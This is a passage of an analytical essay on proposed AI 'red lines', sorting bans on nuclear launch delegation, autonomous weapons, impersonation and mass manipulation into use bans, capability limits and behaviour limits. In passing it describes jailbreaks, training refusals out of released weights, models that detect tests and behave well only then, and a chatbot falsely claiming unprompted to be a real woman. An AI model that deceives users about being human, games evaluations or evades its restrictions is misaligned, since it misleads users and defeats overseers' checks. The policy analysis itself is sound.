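# AI prohibitions that are part use ban and part capability limit

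## Rules on what people do with AI and rules on what AI can do

An AI prohibition bans a use of artificial intelligence, or a kind of AI system, outright instead of allowing it with safeguards. Campaigners and diplomats often call such rules "red lines". Many clearly restrict either what people do with AI or what AI can do. For example, a ban on social scoring, where an authority grades people on their conduct and treats them better or worse accordingly, limits how governments may use software, while a ban on AI that copies itself without permission limits what developers may build. Four of the best-known proposals are harder to classify.

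A ban on letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons reads like an instruction to the governments that own them, because those governments decide whether to keep launch authority or hand it over. But a drafter could address the same danger by forbidding anyone to build a system that can fire a missile on its own. The UN experts' 2026 working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons is based on capability, covering weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. But calls for rules on these weapons usually concern how armed forces deploy and use them.

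Impersonation, where an AI system leads someone to believe they are dealing with a human, can start with a person or with the system. A fraudster may set up a chatbot to pose as a bank clerk, or a companion chatbot may tell a user that it is a real woman in Lyon without anyone having asked it to. People have long practised mass manipulation, which means influencing whole populations by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. The newer worry is that an AI system could persuade better than any human, an ability it would have before anyone misused it.

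### Three kinds of rule

A *use ban* forbids people or organisations from using AI for a stated purpose or in a stated role, whatever the system can do. Mass surveillance is a standard example. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents a ban on surveillance in public spaces as leaving the technology itself unchanged. A system may be capable of such surveillance, but nobody may deploy it for that purpose.

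A *capability limit* forbids making or releasing a system that can do a stated thing, or can do it above a stated level. Under a rule against developing AI that can copy itself, a developer would be in breach as soon as it finished such a system, even if nobody ever used it.

A *behaviour limit* requires developers to build a system that never does a specified thing, even when someone tells it to. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, gives the example of an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf. The agent must not spy through webcams, even where spying would help with a legitimate request.

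Behaviour limits and capability limits are easy to confuse because both apply to the developer. If a model has learned enough biology to help make a pathogen but always refuses to, its developer has kept to a behaviour limit and broken a capability limit. (Whether any developer can guarantee such a refusal is a separate question.) A *hybrid prohibition* is a ban whose wording combines a use with a capability or a behaviour, or one that a drafter could write either as a use ban or as a limit on capability or behaviour. All four proposals are hybrids, though for different reasons.

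### How the campaigners sort the four

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a prominent attempt to get such prohibitions into an international agreement. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), together with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, launched it in September 2025 at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 public figures signed it at launch, and more than 300 have now signed, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners. The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

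The campaigners' own list of next steps sets a more modest goal for the end of 2026, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. As that deadline approached, senior UN officials were still calling for work to begin. In September, Volker Türk appealed for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, a period that extends well past the campaign's deadline (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). The next day, he told the Security Council that humans alone must decide on nuclear use, and again urged states to open talks on a treaty covering autonomous weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). The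 G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December is the only date left on the list of 2026 opportunities in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*.

The campaigners deliberately leave the content of the lines open. Their website offers examples but says the campaign endorses no specific one. When a commenter objected online that the central question was what the lines are, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, replied that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and had to come out of a negotiation. That is a fair answer about a treaty text, but a weaker defense of how the campaigners sorted the lines, since they did publish that sorting and it is not quite consistent.

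The campaigners divide their examples into AI uses and AI behaviours, and by mid-2026 they listed all four proposals under uses. The nuclear launch item fits there well enough because it forbids delegation. The persuasion item, which they added after the campaign began, fits badly because half of it is a capability threshold. It would prohibit deploying systems "with persuasion capabilities that demonstrably exceed human expert levels" that someone uses to manipulate large populations. Experiments described in June by the newsletter Import AI (2026) suggest that AI has already passed that threshold in text conversation.

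The heading "behaviours" is more confusing. Since their launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (2025), the campaigners have explained it as "what the AI systems can do". That phrase describes capability, whereas behaviour is what a system does, or what its designers have made sure it never does. Some of the items fit the explanation better than the heading. One would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation, which is effectively a capability limit. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* likewise treats AI behaviour as a matter of "the technology's own capabilities".

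The OECD.AI post defines a behavioural red line more tightly, as something a system must be designed never to do, even on explicit instruction. It lists impersonation as both a prohibited use and a prohibited behaviour. Nobody may direct a system to impersonate someone, because that enables fraud and manipulation, and the system itself must never pass as human, for instance by claiming to be a real person or to have a physical presence.

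This double listing is less contradictory than it looks, because the use ban concerns mimicking a person's voice, face or prose, while the behaviour limit concerns hiding that a machine is speaking. A clone of a politician's voice, clearly labelled as AI, could break the use ban without breaking the behaviour limit.

In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors classify impersonation only as a behaviour. Their list of behaviours also includes a rule against AI systems physically attacking humans, with a possible exception for authorised military applications. Autonomous weapons, which the campaign and the OECD.AI post both treat as a use, are therefore a possible exception to a behaviour limit in this article.

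The wording shifted again in December 2025, when The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries together in London to discuss red lines. Some wanted to prohibit any AI system "having the capability to autonomously execute or trigger a nuclear launch", and to bar systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities from release. For weapons, participants combined a ban on attacking people without meaningful human control with a ban on deploying any system that cannot tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate. The second rule is an unusual capability limit because it excludes systems that lack an ability, so a more capable weapon might pass. These proposals had notable support but not full consensus. Still, The Future Society, which co-leads the campaign, has now published the nuclear ban both as a use ban and as a capability limit.

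### Taking a prohibition apart

Headings on a list are a poor guide to whether a rule restricts use or capability, so it is safer to analyze the wording of the rule itself. Five questions cover most of the analysis. Whom does the rule bind? Which act does it forbid: developing, selling, deploying or using a system? Which systems does it cover? Does some condition, such as human control or disclosure, lift the ban? Must some effect follow before anyone has broken the rule?

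The answers also determine which class a rule belongs to. A rule is a capability limit if it covers systems "capable of" something and forbids making or releasing them, whatever heading it appears under. It is a use ban if it covers any system and forbids using it for a certain purpose. It is a behaviour limit if it holds the developer responsible for how the system acts, whoever gives the instructions.

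The table applies the five questions to the four proposals as worded on the Global Call's website. A deployer is whoever puts an AI system into use, as distinct from the developer who builds it.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Forbidden act | Systems covered | What lifts the ban | Effect required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Not stated; in practice, nuclear-armed states | Delegating launch authority or critical command-and-control decisions | Any AI system | Nothing | None |
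| Lethal autonomous weapons | Not stated; in practice, armed forces and armed groups | Deploying, using | Weapon systems used for killing a human | Meaningful human control and clear human accountability | None stated |
| Impersonation of humans | Not stated; in practice, deployers and users | Deploying, using | Systems that deceive users about being human | Disclosure that it is AI | A user believes they are dealing with a human |
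| Mass manipulation | Not stated; in practice, deployers | Deploying | Systems demonstrably more persuasive than human experts | Nothing | Manipulation of large populations, perhaps only attempted |

The second column is surprising because each of the four items opens with the word "Prohibiting" but doesn't say who must refrain. This hardly matters for nuclear launch, because only a handful of governments have any launch authority to give away. It matters a good deal for impersonation, where the prohibition could apply to the company that trained the chat model, the shop that put it on its website or the employee who typed "say your name is Anna".

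None of the four forbids development or sale, either. The campaign's items on self-replication and on systems that nobody can switch off do forbid development, so the drafters could have forbidden it here too. Under this wording, a state could stockpile autonomous weapons and be in breach only if it fielded them without the required control.

The scope of these prohibitions then depends largely on their conditions. "Meaningful human control" is a disputed standard for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop when force is used. With that condition, the weapons item prohibits using a weapon without enough human control more than it prohibits the weapon itself. Disclosure is a similar condition for impersonation, but it is easier to recognise.

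The effects column also has a gap. The persuasion item covers systems "used to manipulate" large populations, but a regulator would need to know whether that includes a campaign that changed nobody's mind, and the wording leaves this unclear.

### What depends on the class

Existing law mostly targets uses of AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) collected 127 prohibitions from jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, Brazil and Japan. Sorted by target, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a harmful result whatever the design or intent behind it. The researchers did not sort by uses and behaviours because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate people and companies, so nearly all the prohibitions would have fallen into one category. In the international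 debate, by contrast, thresholds for intolerable risk are largely qualitative or based on capability, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

According to Schwab and colleagues, a capability prohibition implies testing before release, a use prohibition implies policing conduct, and an outcome prohibition implies incident reports and liability. About half of the use prohibitions they found are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. No prohibition in the collection sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. The collection excludes defence and national security, so it does not show how states handle weapons or nuclear launch. Three jurisdictions (the EU, Brazil and Taiwan) also supply more than half of the use prohibitions. Even so, the collection gives drafters an idea of what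 they can copy from existing law and what they would have to invent.

A firm's helpline chatbot might tell callers it is "Anna from the Leeds office". Under a use ban, the firm would be held responsible after the fact. The evidence would be call transcripts, the instructions the firm wrote, and whether a notice appeared on the screen. Under a behaviour limit, the developer would be held responsible, and could be in breach before the firm had signed a contract or any caller had believed the claim. The evidence would be tests in which people try hard to make the model claim to be human. A capability limit would apply to any model that can pass for a person, whatever it actually says. Most current chatbots probably can, so the rule would take almost all of them off the market, including those that never claim to be human.

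Hybrids complicate this further, in ways that depend on how the drafter joins the parts. The persuasion item joins them with "and", so an enforcer would have to show both that a system out-persuades human experts and that someone used it to manipulate a large population. Such a rule would not cover a crude network of fake accounts, or a superhuman persuader that nobody has misused yet. The London wording on weapons contains two separate prohibitions, and breaking either is enough. It catches more, but inspectors would have to examine both the weapon's abilities and the soldiers' conduct. A mixed rule might combine the early warning of a test before release with the familiar enforcement of a rule on conduct, or it might leave enforcers with a threshold nobody can measure and a breach nobody sees in time. The result may well vary by proposal.

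## The case for banning conduct

A drafter could write all four prohibitions without mentioning what an AI system can do. The rules would bar governments from letting software decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, commanders from ordering attacks in which a machine chooses whom to kill, businesses from letting customers believe a chatbot is a person, and anyone from running a campaign that works by deceiving a whole population. Courts and regulators have long experience judging conduct like this, such as whether a seller misled a buyer or an official gave away a power that the law reserved for that official. They have far less practice deciding what software could do if somebody asked it to.

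Rules on conduct also survive changes in technology. A ban on misleading customers applied to door-to-door salesmen and later to telephone sales, and it applies to chatbots without amendment. A limit on systems usually has to rely on something measurable, and that measure can become a poor guide to the danger. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, a critique of military AI, objected that almost no existing model exceeded that threshold and that developers could match the abilities of large models with far less computation. They argued that the threshold in effect exempted the models that armed forces were already using.

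A conduct rule also leaves lawful uses of the same system unrestricted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a powerful but ordinary tool, comparable to electricity. One of their examples is phishing, where an attacker sends a convincing email to trick an employee into giving up a password. Reading public profiles and drafting a persuasive message are innocent tasks on their own, and the model lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a thief. Restrictions tight enough to hinder the thief would also hinder the marketer. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters and staff training for defence, and they think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI.

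Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), adds that limits on what companies may release put the burden on toolmakers, who did not commit the harm, and can deprive everyone else of the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 1995 US bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The parallel is imperfect because an AI agent can take many steps by itself, whereas a bomb recipe needs someone to follow it. *AI as Normal Technology* also leaves military AI out of its analysis, so its support for conduct rules covers impersonation and manipulation but does not extend to weapons or nuclear launch.

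### Overrated and overtrusted

For the two military proposals, much of the case for conduct rules comes from critics who think AI is less reliable than its makers suggest and people trust it too much. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made this argument in February 2026, during a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, Marcus (2026) warned that generative AI was not "remotely reliable enough" for life-or-death decisions. He cited a study of simulated nuclear crises in which, according to a press report, several models chose the nuclear option in 95 percent of cases. That result is weak evidence of unreliability, because a model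 could escalate consistently. If anything, it is a reason to keep AI out of launch decisions however reliable it becomes.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, previously worked on the safety of nuclear and aviation systems. She says generative AI is often around 50 percent accurate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) sets out the four standard levels that safety engineers use for critical equipment. The least strict level allows equipment to fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and the strictest allows no more than one in 10,000.

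A single accuracy figure for all generative AI is weak evidence, however, because accuracy varies with the model and the task, and the best models have improved quickly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which offers better evidence, tested 15 models and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models that were much more accurate still gave different results from one run to the next, did worse when a tester rephrased the request, and often could not tell when they were likely to succeed. The paper dates from February 2026, before the strongest current models came out, but it shows that capability can improve rapidly without a similar improvement in reliability.

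This gap makes a ban on a role attractive. A capability threshold exempts every system below it, including those that are bad at the job somebody has given them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave the answer away. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. No plausible threshold for dangerous capability would have covered it. The same is true of Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues describe their predictions as error-prone and note that neither is a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that most thresholds address.

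Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using "any AI system" as the basis for targeting decisions, which covers simple classifiers as well as the most advanced models. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This demand applies to suppliers, but it still restricts only what the AI is used for and leaves the same model available for other work.

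Supporters of the argument tend to overlook that it works against thresholds of skill but not against capability limits that name a function. A rule against building weapons that can select and engage targets on their own would also cover weapons that do this badly, because selecting the wrong target is still selecting a target.

Overtrust makes a weak system's problems worse. Defense One (2026) reported on a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default way of talking made people more confident but no closer to the truth. In an interview published as Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described a language model that the Israeli military used to translate intercepted Arabic. The model translated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that error, but she argues that under the pressure of war many officers will approve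 whatever the machine recommends, a habit called automation bias that researchers have studied in experiments. She therefore considers the line between autonomous weapons and decision support, where AI recommends and a person formally decides, superficial in practice, and reasons that a model too unreliable for the first is also too unreliable for the second.

That goes a little too far, since the translation error shows that a human check can work. How often it works depends on how much time people have. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, reports that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day (Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). At that pace, even a system that was right 99 percent of the time would produce about one wrong target a day, and somebody would have to spot it among the other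 99. Tests of the model alone wouldn't show whether anyone could spot it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that such tests reveal little about how people handle AI in a hurried, hierarchical setting.

According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to an AI, or follow its advice against their own judgement. This is fairly persuasive about a president considering a nuclear strike, but less so about an officer approving the hundredth target of the day.

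A ban that rests only on unreliability may also have to end once the systems improve. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, thinks nobody should consider any language model "in its current form" for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, which leaves room for later models (Marcus, in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*). Human Rights Watch likewise wants its moratorium to last until states have put rules and guarantees in place. For Khlaaf and West, proving a system fit would require a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for one specific task in one specific setting. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on machines choosing whom to kill needs another reason,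 such as human dignity or the need for someone to answer for a death.

### Opposite fears, the same bans

Marcus and Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social and political harms, both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who fear that it will escape human control. The *Global Call* warns that AI could "soon far surpass human capabilities", which is much closer to Hinton's and Bengio's worry than to Marcus's. It endorses no specific red line, so the signatures are evidence of support for prohibitions in general, and only indirectly for these four.

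People who doubt AI's abilities and people who fear them can support the same rule. Suppose a government let an AI system decide when to launch missiles. A sceptic would worry that the system might mistake a flock of birds for an incoming missile. Someone who fears very capable AI would worry that it might understand the situation perfectly and pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Both would want people to keep the authority to launch, and they wouldn't have to agree on how capable the system is. Similarly, with impersonation, one person may fear that users will believe a chatbot that knows very little, and another that a highly capable chatbot will exploit their belief. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI would help with both.

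The two camps have found some of this common ground themselves. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with forecasters who, unlike them, expect AI to transform the world within a decade. The two sides agreed that AI should not autonomously control critical systems. Arguments from one camp can also support the other's causes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* cites automation bias in support of binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, better known for its warnings about superintelligence, has long campaigned for such rules.

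The agreement could weaken as AI improves, because better systems take away some of the sceptics' reasons for a ban and add to the other camp's. Manipulation already divides them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they complain that existing tests mostly measure whether people change an opinion or give up a small sum. The experiments that Import AI described do not refute this prediction, since someone can win an argument without getting the listener to act against their own interests. If the prediction holds, a ban on superhuman persuaders may do little about the most harmful kind of manipulation, but a ban on the manipulation itself would still apply.

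### Whether existing law is enough

If conduct is what matters, governments may not need new AI rules. A swindler who uses a chatbot still commits fraud, and a shop that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether a person or a program wrote the message. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most high-risk sectors already have heavy regulation that applies with or without AI. The Pentagon took a similar position towards Anthropic. Platformer quotes a senior official's view that "legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user", so suppliers should permit all lawful uses. The same reasoning appeals to governments such as the United States and Russia, which oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

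This argument is serious, and for ordinary fraud it is probably right. The usual reply is that such laws depend on a human whose intent a court can judge. Fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false and meant to gain by it, and there may be no such person when the companion chatbot claims, unprompted, to be a real woman. Most war crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court require intent and knowledge, and an officer who believed a faulty AI recommendation may have had neither. Khlaaf goes further, saying that militaries often use AI systems to "launder accountability".

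The reply works better against some laws than others. Regulators in the United States and the European Union can generally act against a misleading commercial practice without proving that the trader meant to mislead. But consumer law covers traders and their customers, so it is of little use against a government that runs thousands of fake personas before an election. A state is also responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces, whatever the individual officers intended.

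The law of war has a different gap, which would remain even if intent were easy to prove. Commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike, but Sullivan points out that nobody has to add up the harm across strikes. AI that finds many more lawful targets can therefore cause many more civilian deaths without breaking the law. The law of war also applies to a nuclear attack, but no treaty requires a human to make the decision to launch one.

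These gaps support the case for new use bans as much as for limits on systems. A ban on delegation applies to an earlier human act, such as connecting the software to the weapon or putting the chatbot online without a notice, and a court can judge that choice even if nobody intended what followed. It also matters who interprets the existing law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* raises the questions of what a clause permitting "any lawful use" allows and who decides. If the department using the system decides, it is largely supervising itself.

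### When the penalty comes too late

In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce use bans mostly by punishing violations, and they doubt that punishment alone is enough where the stakes are high. A fine can compensate a customer who lost money to a fake bank clerk, but it cannot undo a nuclear launch, which might also destroy the court that should impose the fine. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb an attack, for instance by screening orders for dangerous biological materials. Resilience helps when an attacker still has several obstacles to get past, but a launched missile faces very few.

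Part of the problem goes away if the rule forbids handing the decision to AI, as the campaigners' nuclear item does. A government would then be in breach on the day it delegated launch authority, perhaps years before a crisis. But other states would have to find out about the breach, and a use may leave no trace that outsiders can see. Sullivan points out that a judge notices when a lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented. In war, however, classification rules keep the evidence from outsiders, and even the armed forces may not know whether they hit the right person.

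The strike on a school in Minab, in the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, is a grim example. Months later, Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that it was still unclear whether AI had recommended the target or whether the strike was deliberate. She added that the scale of large language models makes it very hard to work out why one made a particular recommendation, even when it is known to have been involved. Investigators cannot enforce a ban on letting AI choose targets if they cannot establish when it has done so. Requiring armed forces to record each recommendation would help, but they would hold the records themselves.

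General-purpose systems create a further difficulty because an owner can turn them to a forbidden use almost at once. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation efforts could at least rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. They offer this as an objection to capability limits, but it also weakens use bans, since inspectors would have no period of visible preparation in which to raise the alarm. According to Sullivan, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025 and has since given frontier AI tools to millions of personnel. The military could switch a model from drafting supply requests to ranking targets on the same day, with only new instructions and access to different data.

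Anthropic's restrictions were in effect a private use ban, and they lasted only as long as the customer accepted them. The Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk on 27 February 2026. Less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used its model Claude in the opening operations against Iran. The department then had to look for another AI supplier, Fortune (2026) reported, but a new supplier could agree to different terms. Sullivan concludes that, in high-stakes operations, the law of war should govern how developers design and build these systems as well as the strike itself, so that their use is lawful by default.

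## The case for limiting the AI system itself

A use ban works only if people obey it or someone catches those who don't. A rule on the system applies earlier, while the developer is building it, and affects everyone who later uses the product. A fraudster can ignore a law against posing as a bank clerk, but can't make a chatbot pose as one if it never claims to be human. The rule also covers cases without a fraudster, such as a companion chatbot that claims, unprompted, to be a woman in Lyon.

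Supporters of such rules disagree about whether it is enough to make the system refuse or whether it should lack the ability altogether.

### Proof before release

Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of behaviour limits, and the title of his essay *Make AI safe or make safe AI?* sums up the choice as he sees it. In the World Economic Forum article, he and his co-authors call today's usual practice retroactive because developers build a system first and then try to reduce its harmful tendencies. They want developers to design for safety from the start and to give high-confidence guarantees that a system will stay within the limits.

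According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, policymakers, regulators and experts first define a red line precisely enough to test. The developer must then show before release that the system will not cross it. A developer who cannot show this must redesign the system. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous or wait until it harms someone.

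The developer would make this showing in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument of the kind Khlaaf and West want for military AI. For the helpline chatbot called Anna, the top claim might be that it will never tell a caller it is human. The developer would break that into smaller claims: that the chatbot says it is an AI when a caller asks directly, that it still does so when the firm has given it a human name, and that it gives the same answer after an hour of coaxing. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest.

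Tests provide some evidence, but they cover only the conversations that somebody thought to try. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard, meaning a mathematical demonstration that software has a certain property, but it accepts that other approaches are possible. It also recommends built-in safeguards in case the safety argument is wrong, such as a monitor that shuts the system down when it detects a violation. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists, had already placed the burden of proof on developers in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which listed "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as ways to meet that burden.

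Nuclear power is the model for this approach. Before an operator may start a reactor, it must show that the probability of a serious failure is extremely low. As the OECD.AI post points out, the regulator does not lower that standard if the operator doesn't yet know how to meet it. The standard is based on the protection the public needs, and engineers have to find a way to provide it. This is a good answer to the claim that regulators may demand only what the industry can already deliver.

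### Three tests of a good line

Russell and his co-authors want a behaviour limit to pass three tests. The first is clarity: the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, which means a violation should do severe harm and clearly fall outside what society accepts. The third is universality, which means the limit should apply in the same way across contexts, places and times.

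The paper then acknowledges that some of its nine examples fail. A rule against advising on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between countries. The groups that discrimination law protects also vary between countries. The paper stresses that it is not recommending that governments enact everything on the list.

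The four hybrid proposals would fare differently on clarity and universality. Handing a nuclear launch decision to software is very clearly unacceptable, and for the same reasons in every country. A rule against AI systems attacking people looks equally strong, but a possible exception for authorised military use is hard to reconcile with universality. Impersonation is fairly clearly unacceptable when a system claims to be human, but less so when a user has asked for a role-playing game and knows they are talking to an AI. Mass manipulation, which is not among the nine, is the least clear of the four because advertisers and political candidates also try to persuade people.

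The article also makes the unusual demand that compliance be difficult, much harder than adding a simple filter to the system's output. A filter that deleted the words "I am human" might satisfy a narrowly drafted impersonation rule without making anyone better at building safe systems. The aim is for behaviour limits to raise the standard of safety engineering as well as prevent particular harms. This is reasonable, but it gives companies grounds to complain that regulators chose a limit partly because it was hard to comply with.

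### Whether anyone could comply

The most damaging objection comes from the proponents themselves. The OECD.AI post considers whether the developers of today's language models can prove that their systems will stay within a given line, and concludes that "probably they cannot", for two reasons. First, developers cannot trace in detail why a model produces a particular output, so they cannot make the quantitative statements that a safety case needs. Second, even if they could, the analysis would probably show that the model does cross the line. Language models learn largely by imitating text written by people, who say that they have bodies, childhoods and plans for the weekend, so a model that imitates them well will tend to produce the same claims.

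Deliberate attacks make proof harder still. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and a low average failure rate offers little reassurance when people are searching for the failures. Suppose a model wrongly claimed to be human in one conversation in a million. With 100 million conversations a day, that would be 100 breaches a day, even before anyone published a prompt that produced the claim every time. The nuclear comparison is weaker here because, although plants have to guard against saboteurs, people can't make a pump fail by trying different prompts.

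A strict behaviour limit might therefore keep every current chatbot off the market, and its supporters accept this. The OECD.AI post argues that developers who cannot make a rigorous case should invest in new designs whose safety others can verify, and that the public should not have to risk extinction because companies don't understand their own products. This argument is persuasive for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but much less so for a shop's chatbot that occasionally claims to have had a human experience.

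Regulators should vary the standard of proof with the harm a system could cause. In remarks to NDTV, Russell urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A regulator could then demand near-certainty about a system connected to weapons and accept a low, measured failure rate from a customer-service bot. This would make behaviour limits workable now, but they would no longer be simple absolute bans, because each would permit some rate of violations.

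### Removing the ability

The main argument for capability limits is that they don't depend on the user's honesty or on a promise about how the model will behave in every future conversation. A refusal is only as reliable as the training behind it. Someone can get past it with a jailbreak, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with some skill can download them and train the refusal away. Neither method helps a user whose model lacks the ability in the first place.

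Three of the five red lines in the IDAIS statement limit the AI system itself. They rule out systems that can replicate or improve themselves without people's explicit approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers and regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. The last red line protects the safety case, because if a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, good results are evidence only of how the model behaves when it detects a test. The scientists proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and that countries gain access to global markets only if an international audit finds their rules adequate.

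But developers do not install abilities one at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, even though they may look like a collection aimed at specific capabilities. If so, nobody can remove the ability to impersonate a person and leave the rest. A model that can write convincing dialogue for a novel can also write it for a fraudster. The ability to persuade is similarly tied to the abilities to explain, reassure and guess what a listener already believes.

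Developers can partly limit a model's narrow technical knowledge by leaving the relevant papers out of its training data. For the military proposals, a better approach is to limit the system's connections, since its capability also depends on them. A language model with no link to a missile cannot fire one, however clever it is, and engineers can build a launch system so that software alone cannot trigger a launch. A limit on the complete system can therefore be quite precise even when a limit on the model cannot. Limiting connections doesn't help with impersonation or manipulation, because the system only has to produce text.

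Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has applied a prohibition aimed at AI products. It bans "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). An amendment to the EU's AI Act introduced the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The OECD.AI post had listed such material under forbidden uses.

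A legislature can base a ban on nudification on a product's purpose, its capability or its lack of safeguards, and the choice changes which products the ban covers. A ban based on purpose covers an app that somebody built or advertised for undressing people, and the advertisement may be all the evidence a regulator needs. It would not cover a general image editor that does the same on request. A ban based on capability would cover nearly every good image generator, because a model that has learned to draw the human body can draw it without clothes. A ban based on a lack of safeguards also covers general editors, but lets a developer comply by making the product refuse such requests, which amounts to a behaviour limit. This third version looks the most practical for general-purpose products because it addresses the harm and leaves the editor on sale, although regulators would have to decide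 how strong a safeguard must be.

### A cap on general ability

If nobody can remove dangerous abilities one at a time, a regulator could limit how capable the whole system becomes. OpenAI, which would have to obey such a limit, proposed one in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer may pass each threshold only after showing that it has sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

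The suggested measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of two means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually report the score's logarithm, called pretraining loss.

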